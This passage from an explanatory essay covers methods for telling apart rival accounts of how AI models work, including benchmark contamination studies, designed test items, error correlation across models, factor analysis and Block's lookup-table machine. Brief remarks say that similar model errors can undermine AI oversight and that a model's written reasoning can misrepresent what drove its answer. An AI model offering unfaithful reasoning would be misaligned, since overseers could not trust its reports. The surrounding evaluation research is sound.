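If two rival accounts both predict that the model has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, the result is unpredictable but provides no evidence about which account is true. Making a benchmark harder therefore doesn't necessarily make it better at separating accounts.

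T-optimal design, another method, generally requires the tester to assume in advance that one of the accounts is true. Expected information avoids this by averaging over both accounts, but the tester still needs a probability from each. If an account has an adjustable quantity, such as how often the model uses the shortcut, the tester has to average over its plausible values, which can bring the two predictions closer together. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023) notes that expected information can also guide experiments to estimate such a quantity. It doesn't protect against an account that nobody has thought of, since items that separate accounts A and B may not separate either from C.

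### A hundred copies of one model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested for this shortcut in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They further trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting values of the final layer, which produces the answer.

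On the standard MNLI test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Their item-level records were also similar, with two copies giving the same answer to 93.1% of the 9,815 items on average and all 100 getting the same 6,526 items right. Most of these items couldn't separate the accounts, because the shortcut and the grammar usually lead to the same answer.

The researchers then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs written to expose three shortcuts, including the one based on shared words. On pairs where that shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On the simplest of these pairs, where the subject and object swap places, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

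Every copy got at least 93% of the pairs right where the shortcut works. The best copy therefore answered yes to at least 93% of pairs when yes was correct, but to only 45% when it was wrong. It must have used something besides the shared words, and it wasn't just guessing, even though its 55% score on the pairs where the shortcut fails is close to the 50% that guessing would give. The worst copy answered yes about equally often in both cases, as the shortcut account predicts.

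None of the copies had fully learned the grammar. For example, "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply "The senators helped the managers", but no copy got more than 4% of such passive sentences right. The copies' other scores therefore reflect a mix of grammar and shortcuts, in proportions that depended partly on chance in training. McCoy, Min and Linzen warn that a conclusion drawn from one copy of a model may not hold for another.

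The differences don't seem to be noise in the test. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how Juneja and colleagues checked which copies' weights they could gradually change into another copy's without producing much worse models along the way. This divided the copies into almost the same two groups as their HANS scores did.

### New problems for an old test

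GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. A model could score well on it by working out the answers or by having seen the problems in training. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style and kept them private. A model can't answer these by recalling the public problems.

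The worst models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the old ones. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. Phi-2's score dropped by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, so it can't have relied on recall alone. The best models of the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop.

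A small drop doesn't show that a model has memorised little. In the formula for a mixed system, s = k + (1 − k)c, stored answers don't help with new problems, so the score on those is c. Suppose two models have each stored the answers to half of the public problems:

| | New problems | Public problems | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| Stronger model | 95% | 97.5% | 2.5 points |

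The stronger model would have solved nearly all the memorised problems anyway. The two accounts therefore predict nearly the same results on a test this easy for it, and only harder new problems would separate them clearly.

Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the small drops. The best models might be able to solve such problems regardless of what they had memorised, or their developers might have kept the test out of the training data. They favoured the first because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and its developer is unlikely to have kept the test out of only the largest model's training data.

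A large drop doesn't necessarily mean that a model had seen the test. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the public problems tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on similar problems, or used GSM8k scores to choose which version of a model to release.

### Changing the numbers in a problem

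Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, altered existing problems instead of writing new ones. They turned 100 GSM8k questions into templates in which the names and numbers could be changed, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models on the 50 sets of 100 questions. For 21 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the scores on the altered sets. Changing the numbers reduced accuracy more than changing the names.

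Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some original questions might have leaked into the training data. They also took the results as support for the broader hypothesis that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning.

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) questioned whether most of the drops were real, because a score on only 100 questions is imprecise. Llama 3 8B Instruct, for instance, got 74 of the original questions right, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 65% to 82%. Its scores on the altered sets, from about 69% to 81%, all fall within that range. When they tested each of the 25 models separately, three did significantly worse on the altered questions and one did significantly better. They also found some evidence of a general decline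 in two overlapping groups of seven models chosen to be roughly independent, with p-values of 0.047 and 0.078.

Ivanova and colleagues didn't have the results for each question. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez reran the test on 20 of the models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026). They could match each altered question to its original, so they could separate the difficulty of a question from the effect of altering it. They found a significant change for eight models, before correcting for the number of models tested.

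The altered questions also required harder arithmetic, a difficulty unrelated to recall. In the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed as an illustration, the original question has 62 toys, but the altered versions have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated from separate addition tests that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. That 4.5-point gap is most of the model's overall 5.9-point drop, though one template may not be typical. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points.

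Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the altered questions contained larger numbers overall, which contradicts Mirzadeh and colleagues' claim that the range hadn't increased significantly. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for the size of the numbers, the effect of altering the questions was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Larger numbers could explain at least part of the effect for those four, although this doesn't prove that the effect was zero.

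All of these results are for models from 2024 or earlier, and the 2026 reanalysis covers only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Długosz and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to the most capable models.

### Matched controls

The main objection to designed items is that changing an item to separate two accounts may also make it harder for other reasons, as the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic illustrate. Testers can address this by adding a matched control, an item with the same extra demands for which both accounts predict the same result. They can then compare the drop in score on the designed item with the drop on the control.

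Zhang and colleagues matched their new problems to the old ones in number of steps and size of answers so that the two sets would be equally hard. People solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. People asked to pick out the one new problem in a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Two models trained only on data from before GSM8k's publication also did about equally well on both sets, though this check is weak if the models could solve few problems of either kind.

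The designed items and controls should also start from similar scores. Otherwise, which group appears more affected can depend on the scale used to measure the drop. In an invented example, accuracy falls from 95% to 90% on the controls and from 60% to 50% on the designed items. The designed items show the larger drop in percentage points, but the controls show the larger proportional drop in the odds of success. The odds fall from 19 to 9 on the controls, a factor of 2.1, and from 1.5 to 1 on the designed items, a factor of 1.5.

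Długosz and colleagues varied the answer format to control for arithmetic. When the model wrote a short program and a computer ran it, larger numbers no longer predicted failure. Altering the questions still reduced Phi-2's accuracy when the researchers reworded the worked examples in the prompt, but not when Phi-2 wrote programs. This suggests that Phi-2 chose suitable calculations but made mistakes in carrying them out.

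Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B showed the effect only with the original prompt, and larger numbers had little effect on either model. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than learned patterns, though they acknowledge that sensitivity to the format could produce similar results. New formats can also cause new failures, as with Llama 3 8B, which often gave empty answers after the rewording.

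GSM-Symbolic's largest drops in accuracy came from adding an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and "five of them were a bit smaller than average". The right answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model, by up to 65 percentage points, and Ivanova and colleagues found each drop significant.

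Arithmetic slips can't easily explain an answer that is exactly five too low, and the models' working shows that they subtracted five. But the subtraction could come from matching the problem to similar ones in training, or from assuming that a school problem mentions only numbers the solver needs. A remark without a number would be a useful control, because the assumption about numbers would not lead a model to act on it. Ivanova and colleagues also suggest testing the models after telling them that some of the information may be irrelevant.

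Mirzadeh and colleagues gave the models eight worked versions of the same problem without the remark. These should have made the correct method obvious, but they didn't help several of the models, although some that were weaker on the ordinary problems improved considerably. Eight examples of other problems with remarks to ignore didn't help Llama 3 8B either. Not knowing the method therefore doesn't fully explain the failures, but the controls don't show why only some models could use the examples.

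### Routes through Manhattan

Designed items can also test whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict the next turn in taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The most accurate model, trained on random routes, chose a legal turn 99% of the time.

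This accuracy could come from a coherent street map or from cruder information about which turns are possible. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, sorted 4,516 intersections by their legal turns and got only 104 groups. A model that represented the group but not the specific intersection could still make a legal turn every time. Beckmann and colleagues add that later work by Vafa and colleagues (2025) found signs that sequence models tend to group situations by the moves they allow.

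Vafa and colleagues therefore used tests that depend on the exact intersection. In one, two taxi trips reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination. A model with a coherent map should accept the same onward routes for both. In the other, the researchers forced the taxi to make detours. The models did poorly on both tests, and a street map reconstructed from their outputs looked little like Manhattan. The researchers concluded that the models had no coherent map.

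A model could also fail these tests if it had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position. Beckmann and colleagues argue that this happened to the model that learned from random routes. They decoded the taxi's position from the model's internal activity after each route in 146 pairs. The decoded position was the correct shared intersection for both routes in every pair, even though the model failed the test on 94 of them.

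The test trips were also much longer than the training trips, with a median distance to the destination of 32 moves, compared with nine. To isolate the effect of distance, Beckmann and colleagues kept the two routes fixed and moved the destination farther away. The model's score on the shared-intersection test fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but the decoded position at the end of both routes was still correct in 99.8% of cases, so most of the fall must come from what happened later in the trip. A model with a badly incoherent map would probably have scored poorly with nearby destinations too.

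Detours had a similar side effect. Beckmann and colleagues found that a single forced turn disturbed the model's representation of the taxi's position no more than an ordinary turn did. But repeated forced turns left the taxi far from its destination after many moves, which rarely happened in training, and the model made an illegal turn on about a quarter of these rides.

Vafa and colleagues were right that the model navigates unreliably on unfamiliar trips. Their explanation, that it lacks a coherent map, looks wrong for this model but may still be right for models that learned from other kinds of route. A later study, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), used test pairs that don't require planning over longer distances than in training, so a failure on them is better evidence of an incoherent map.

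### Images on which models disagree

A computer can search for items that separate rival accounts if each account is a working model. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) proposed this for comparing neural networks as models of human vision. The method starts with an image of random noise and gradually changes it until two networks classify it differently, for example one as a cat and the other as a truck. People then classify the image. They can't agree with both networks, so their answers are evidence against at least one of them.

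The method doesn't require knowing the correct label in advance, because the networks should predict people's answers. It differs in this way from the usual search for adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a network give a wrong answer. Testers could apply the same idea to language models by writing the shortcut and grammar accounts as programs and searching for sentence pairs on which the programs disagree.

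The images in such a comparison may look nothing like photographs, so a network that does worse on them may not do worse on ordinary pictures. The network that does better may also be a poor model of human vision, since people might see neither a cat nor a truck.

*Controversial stimuli* also describes an earlier method, MAD competition. It changes an existing image so that one model's response rises or falls while the other's stays the same, then switches the models' roles. If people's responses don't change, that is evidence against the model whose response did.

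## Comparing the errors of different systems

Controversial images are designed to make two systems disagree. Ordinary test items can also help to compare systems, since two systems with equal scores may fail on different items, but every system must answer the same ones.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this with what they call error consistency. Two systems agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. Accurate systems often agree by luck. If their success rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

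expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which rescales the observed agreement so that chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two systems each get 80 of 100 items right. Their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 90 items, κ is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.69. Both systems then fail on the same 15 items, compared with about four if their errors were independent.

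A gap in accuracy between two systems limits how high κ can be. Systems that score 95% and 60% can agree on at most 65% of the items, so κ can't exceed 0.15 even if the weaker system fails on everything the stronger one misses. κ works best on systems of similar accuracy.

### People and image classifiers

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one experiment, each image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these images, the average κ was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network.

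The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system that scored highly on a benchmark of similarity to the brain. Its κ with people was 0.066, no higher than ResNet-50's, while its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711. Two networks of different designs, one with 18 layers and the other with 121, had a κ of 0.793 with each other on line drawings.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies, while the networks' strategies are fairly similar to each other. They call similar errors a "necessary, but not a sufficient" condition for similar strategies. For example, two sorting programs can use different steps and still always produce the same list.

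The condition isn't always necessary either. Two copies of the calculator in the arithmetic test work in exactly the same way, but they make errors at random, so they agree on 52% of the problems, which is the chance level, and κ is zero. Two recallers that had stored different random parts of the pool would also have a κ of zero. A low κ is therefore evidence of different processes only if each system tends to repeat its own errors and the systems have learned from similar material. The κ of 0.331 between people helps here because it shows that their errors on these images were consistent enough for a network to match.

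Two systems can have a high κ just because the same items are hard for both. In the earlier example of familiar and unfamiliar items, two systems that both fit account B would have a κ of 0.51 even if their errors were otherwise independent.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer a system gives. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the multiple-choice results on two public leaderboards to find out how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong:

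| Leaderboard | Models | Agreement if wrong answers were random | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 13% | 42% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, each of these factors was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement. More accurate models made more similar errors, even after accounting for such factors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, using a measure that accounts for the probability a model gives to each option.

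Two models on HELM, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Agreement this close might mean that the models share components. If they do, they are hardly two separate pieces of evidence about how language models work.

Faulty answer keys can also make models look alike, especially accurate ones. In a hypothetical test with four options per question, 1% of the answer keys are wrong, and each model makes independent errors, picking at random among the wrong options. Two models that get 60% of the correctly keyed questions right would choose the same option on about 34% of the questions that both appear to miss. For two models that get 95% right, the figure would be about 81%, because on most of these questions both models are right and the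 key is wrong. Kim and colleagues treated the keys as correct, so their results don't show how much of the similarity between accurate models comes from faulty keys.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identifies 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 models tested got wrong. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong option. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, depending on the question. Reviewers with limited time could start with the questions on which every model chose the same "wrong" answer.

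### Shared errors without a faulty key

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, the collection used to train the hundred copies of BERT. The models judged how the two sentences in each pair were related. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. A wrong answer key is less of a worry here because the correct label for each pair was the majority view of 100 people.

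The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. (For two equally accurate systems, this correlation equals κ.) Kohli converts it into an effective number of independent models:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten models judging answers, so together they provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent models. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, including those from different companies. If nine models all fail an item in the way an explanation predicts, this therefore supports the explanation much less than nine independent failures would.

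To check whether shared difficulty could explain the correlation, Kohli sorted the sentence pairs into three groups by how much the 100 people disagreed about them. In a simulation where the models' errors were independent within each group, a majority vote was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real vote. Kohli estimated that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% when the pairs were sorted into ten groups. But this sorting reflects difficulty for people, and other pairs may be hard for models.

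The wrong answers provide a better clue. When all nine models were wrong, about half of their answers were "contradiction", the correct label for only 16.5% of the pairs. Perhaps the models share too broad a criterion for contradiction. They could have learned it from similar training data and still apply it through quite different processes.

Two systems can make the same error even if they work differently. Suppose a widely copied times table gives 7 × 8 as 54. A recaller and a calculator that learned from it will both answer 54. Asked for 17 × 8, the calculator will add 80 and 54 to get 134, while a recaller that has stored the correct answer will give 136. The shared error is evidence of a common source, but to learn anything about the process, the tester needs another item that uses the wrong value as an intermediate step.

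A tempting wrong option can have a similar effect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a test question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and attributes this to shared misconceptions. But the models could still have reached the same wrong option through different processes.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge. It lists several possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading, unstated scoring conventions and disagreement among the human raters, and concludes that "our data cannot tell them apart." To separate these causes, researchers would need to change one at a time, for example by spelling out the conventions or training two models of the same design on different data.

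### One ability or many small ones

Psychologists have had a similar argument for more than a century about why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, recounts that Charles Spearman explained this pattern in 1904 with a single general ability, g, while Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that it could arise because tests draw on overlapping samples of many abilities.

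In Spearman's account, a person's score on test 1 is

a₁ × g + a part specific to test 1.

The number a₁ is the loading of test 1, which measures how strongly the score depends on g. If g and the scores all have a variance of 1, and the specific parts are independent of g and of each other, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 is a₁ × a₂.

Thomson's account has no general ability. Suppose there are N small abilities, which vary independently from person to person with a variance of 1. Test 1 adds up a random share p of them, and test 2 a random share q. The correlation follows in three steps:

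1. The scores have variances of pN and qN, one unit for each ability used.
2. On average, the tests have pqN abilities in common. Only these contribute to the covariance, so it is also pqN on average.
3. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives an average correlation of pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq).

Since √(pq) is √p × √q, this is Spearman's formula with loadings of √p and √q. With 1,000 abilities, a test that uses 640 and a test that uses 360 have about 230 in common, and their correlation is 230/480, or 0.48. Adding a third test that uses 250 gives:

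| Tests | Many small abilities | One general ability | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | √(0.64 × 0.36) | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | √(0.64 × 0.25) | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 2 and 3 | √(0.36 × 0.25) | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |

Statisticians call this a one-factor pattern because a single underlying quantity is enough to reproduce all the correlations, but the pattern doesn't prove that such a quantity exists.

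Thomson's correlations match the pattern only on average, since the overlap between two particular tests depends on chance. With 1,000 abilities, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 typically differs from 0.48 by about 0.015. With 25 abilities, it differs by about 0.10, and a large enough study could detect that a single factor doesn't quite fit. But someone who believes in a general ability can explain the misfit by adding smaller factors for particular subjects. When there are very many small abilities and everything follows a normal distribution, the two accounts imply the same distribution of test scores, so testing more people wouldn't distinguish them.

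Training experiments might help distinguish Thomson's account from one based on a general factor, g. If a system improves at one small ability, Thomson's account predicts gains only on the tests that use it. A gain in g should raise every score in proportion to the test's loading on g.

### A general factor in language models

Researchers have looked for the same pattern by treating language models as the test-takers. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed models from the Hugging Face website after removing near-duplicates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers a later set of models, and Krakauer used published scores for models from several large developers. All three found one dominant factor:

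| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In people, one factor usually explains 40% to 50% of the variance in test scores. In a fourth analysis, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but up to three factors explained more than would be expected from random data.

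A strong first factor makes it reasonable to summarise models with one number, as capability indices do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge, though, that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do. A strong first factor is much weaker evidence that the models have one general ability, for the reason Thomson gave and because the models differ so much in size, age and training.

An invented example shows how large the second effect can be. Three generations of models average 40%, 60% and 80% on each of five tests. Within a generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5 points, and a model's score on one test doesn't help predict its score on another. Across all the models, any two tests still have a correlation of 0.91, and the first factor explains 93% of the variance. Developers could have produced this pattern by adding more data on every subject in each generation.

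Krakauer tested for this by removing the trend over time from each benchmark's scores. The first factor then explained 77% of the variance instead of 90%, so release dates account for only part of the pattern. But removing the trend doesn't correct for model size, and a large model and a small one released on the same day will still differ on nearly everything. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters. This leaves plenty of variation unexplained, but the amount and quality of training data could account for much of it. Comparing models with the same size and amount of training would be a better test.

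The models also aren't independent of one another. Many are adapted versions of the same few originals, and most developers train on overlapping text from the internet. Removing near-duplicates, as Ilić and Gignac did, reduces the first problem but not the second. The tests aren't independent either, since nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 came from MMLU. A model that handled MMLU's question format badly would score lower on all nine.

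One factor alone fitted their data poorly. They got an acceptable fit by adding a second factor for knowledge and reading, along with extra links between three pairs of similar tests. This is a bifactor model, in which each score depends on a general factor, a narrower factor and noise. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out a version for benchmark items with one narrower factor per benchmark:

score = a × g + b × s + noise,

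where s is specific to the benchmark and uncorrelated with g. Thomson's account can produce this pattern as well, if tests on related subjects share more small abilities than other tests do. Ilić and Gignac themselves leave open whether their general factor reflects intelligence or acquired knowledge.

Krakauer looked for specialisation by removing the first factor and correlating what was left of the benchmark scores. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, and the average was −0.24. The arithmetic would produce such an average even without the specialised abilities that Krakauer infers beneath the general one. Removing the first factor forces each model's remaining scores, weighted by the loadings, to add up to zero, so a model that is above zero on one benchmark must be below it on another. With five benchmarks, nearly equal loadings and similar amounts of leftover variation, the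 average correlation must be about −0.25. Particular pairs of benchmarks may still be informative, since those that test harder reasoning remained positively correlated, but 19 models are too few to be confident.

### Factors among the items of one test

Factor analysis can also use individual items in place of whole tests. Jiang and colleagues used it this way to find the bAbI clusters that matched the answer words. They grouped puzzles with similar loadings on three factors, and a second method of factor analysis gave consistent results.

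Such clusters can arise if models differ in which answer they give most often, because each model will get the puzzles with that answer right and many of the rest wrong. An analyst with only the marks might have mistaken the clusters for three kinds of deduction.

Jiang and colleagues found four main factors in MMLU-Pro. They gave GPT-5 the 100 questions with the largest loadings on each factor, asked it to suggest what the questions had in common, and revised its labels by hand:

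- formal, quantitative modelling in several steps
- recall of specialist facts with simple reasoning
- understanding and explaining concepts
- applying knowledge to particular cases

The factors don't correspond to school subjects, so two physics questions could have their largest loadings on different factors. As a check, Jiang and colleagues compared models' scores on each group of questions with their scores on two other benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science) and Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics). They expected the quantitative factor to be related to both, and the factor for applying knowledge to be more closely related to GPQA. The results broadly matched these expectations, and the other two factors had weaker correlations with both benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues call their findings "descriptive rather than definitive" and the factor labels exploratory.

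The caution is justified, because correlations don't identify a unique set of factors. Suppose test A has loadings of 0.8 on calculation and 0.3 on recall, and test B has loadings of 0.3 on calculation and 0.8 on recall. If the two factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between the tests is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.48. An analyst could instead use a general factor, on which both tests have a loading of 0.78, and a second factor for being better at calculation than at recall, on which A has a loading of 0.35 and B has −0.35. The correlation is still 0.48. Jiang and colleagues used varimax rotation, a standard procedure for finding factors on which the items' loadings tend to be either large or small. This makes the factors easier to name, but the alternatives fit the data just as well.

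The factors' names can also be doubtful. In a separate analysis of the original MMLU, Jiang and colleagues found five factors and reused all four labels they had used for MMLU-Pro. The example question for the factor labeled as understanding and explaining concepts asks for the name of a deliberately hidden part of the internet, which looks more like a test of recall. The repeated labels might mean that the same abilities matter in both benchmarks, or only that GPT-5 and the researchers described different groups of questions in similar words. Researchers could test this by giving the labels to people who haven't seen the loadings and asking them to predict which factor each new question will depend on.

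## Systems that behave alike but work differently inside

Repeated runs, item features and designed items can separate two accounts of how a system works only if the accounts predict different behaviour for some input. If two systems would respond to every possible input with the same probabilities, after the same delay and with the same visible working, no behavioural record could distinguish them, because such a record contains only responses, delays and visible working.

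### A machine that stores every conversation

In the Turing test, a human judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, asked whether a machine that could reply sensibly to anything a judge might type would have to be intelligent. He argued that it wouldn't, and described a machine that works like this:

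1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A huge team of programmers lists all those in which the second speaker's replies are sensible.
2. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. The judge types another sentence. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with these three sentences, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is over.

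The machine would always reply sensibly, but Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever remark it made would be one a programmer had already thought of. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. That process needn't be like human thought, and Block would count Martians with quite different thought processes as intelligent. Someone who rejects his conclusion about intelligence can still accept that a list and a thinking person could produce equally sensible conversations.

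Block answered the objection that nobody could build his machine by saying that it only has to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. To estimate its size, he started with 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour-long conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing only one reply to each of the judge's remarks would save space, but 50 remarks would still lead to about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

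This answer works for his purpose, but someone testing a real system can rule out the list because no computer could hold it. The same reasoning rules out some much smaller tables. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a table of their products would take up about 5 × 10²¹ bits, more than 300 million times the capacity of a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters. If such a model can multiply randomly chosen ten-digit numbers, it must do more than look up whole answers, though it could be calculating in any of several ways.

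To use this argument, the tester must know how much the system can store, which is a fact about how it works inside. Block made a similar point about a proposal to call a system intelligent only if it replies sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. Anyone who adds this condition has accepted that the internal process matters.

Block's example concerns every reply the machine could give, but real tests cover only some inputs. Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that systems that behave identically on those inputs may behave differently on others.

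### Mental images and lists of statements

Psychologists in the 1970s disagreed about whether people imagine an object as something like a picture or as a set of abstract statements, or propositions, such as "line 1 meets line 2 at a right angle". Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not settle the question.

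One of his examples was an experiment in which people saw a tilted letter and had to decide whether it was normal or a mirror image. Suppose that the mind works with pictures, in three stages:

- E encodes the letter as a picture.
- T rotates the picture by a small angle, and the mind repeats this until the letter is upright.
- D compares the picture with a stored one and gives the answer.

Let f be a rule that translates each picture into a list of statements, and f⁻¹ the rule that translates it back. Anderson constructed a rival account that uses only statements between stages:

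E* = fE, T* = fTf⁻¹ and D* = Df⁻¹,

where the rightmost operation comes first. With one rotation, the whole sequence is

D*T*E* = Df⁻¹ × fTf⁻¹ × fE = DTE,

because each f⁻¹ cancels the f that comes before it. The two accounts therefore predict the same answer to every letter. They also predict the same response times, provided that each step takes equally long under both. For this to be true, the mind that uses statements may have to translate and rotate very quickly.

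Translating a list into a picture and back at every step seems far-fetched, and Anderson pointed out that a simpler process often does the same job. To rotate a letter, the mind could change the angle recorded in its list by a small amount at each step. He concluded that testing any claim about how the mind stores information requires assumptions about the processes that use it.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions. One assumption Hayes-Roth criticised was that an invertible rule such as f always links the two accounts. For example, suppose the picture includes the thickness of a letter's lines but the list of statements doesn't. No rule can recover the thickness from the list, so only the picture account predicts that people could answer a later question about it. If people can answer it, a defender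 of the statement account can add thickness to the list, but this changes the account to fit the result.

Response times and limits on mental resources can also make some accounts less plausible. Anderson discussed findings that seemed to show people match complex shapes as quickly as simple ones, but take longer over complex verbal material. An account with only one kind of representation can reproduce this result if it assumes that the mind processes words more slowly than it could, an assumption Anderson called "outrageously inefficient". He thought such evidence might eventually show that people have two kinds of representation, but not that one of them is pictorial.

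He also acknowledged that knowledge of the brain might rule out the very fast steps that his rival account sometimes needs, though nobody had that knowledge in 1978. Developers of language models know how many operations a model performs for each token, so they can reject an account that requires more.

The number of reasoning tokens, a rough equivalent of response time, differed between two ciphers that o1 decoded equally accurately. However, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, warn that a longer trace doesn't necessarily mean more of the mental process a researcher has in mind, and that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent what determined its answer. They recommend testing many related effects and comparing models that differ in design or training. A single model that behaves like people shows at most that its way of producing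 the behaviour is possible.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Small neural networks can produce the same answers through different processes. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add whole numbers modulo 59, which means that counting starts again at 0 after 58. Hours on a clock also wrap around, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

Two of the algorithms they found begin by placing the numbers around a circle. On an ordinary clock face, each hour is 30° from the next.

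**The clock algorithm** adds the angles of the two numbers. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, or one full turn and 30°, which is the position of 1. The network can do this with trigonometric identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

These require it to multiply values that depend on the first number by values that depend on the second. Its attention mechanism, which controls how information moves between positions in the input, makes this possible.

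**The pizza algorithm** finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this midpoint is at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. For 12 and 1, it is also at 15°, but close to the edge. For 6 and 7, it is on the opposite side of the circle, at 195°. All three pairs add up to 1, and their midpoints are on the same straight line through the centre. The network therefore only has to determine which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint, which it can do with absolute values, without multiplying the inputs together.

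The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 12 and 6 and 1 and 7 both have their midpoint at the centre, although the first pair adds up to 6 and the second to 8.

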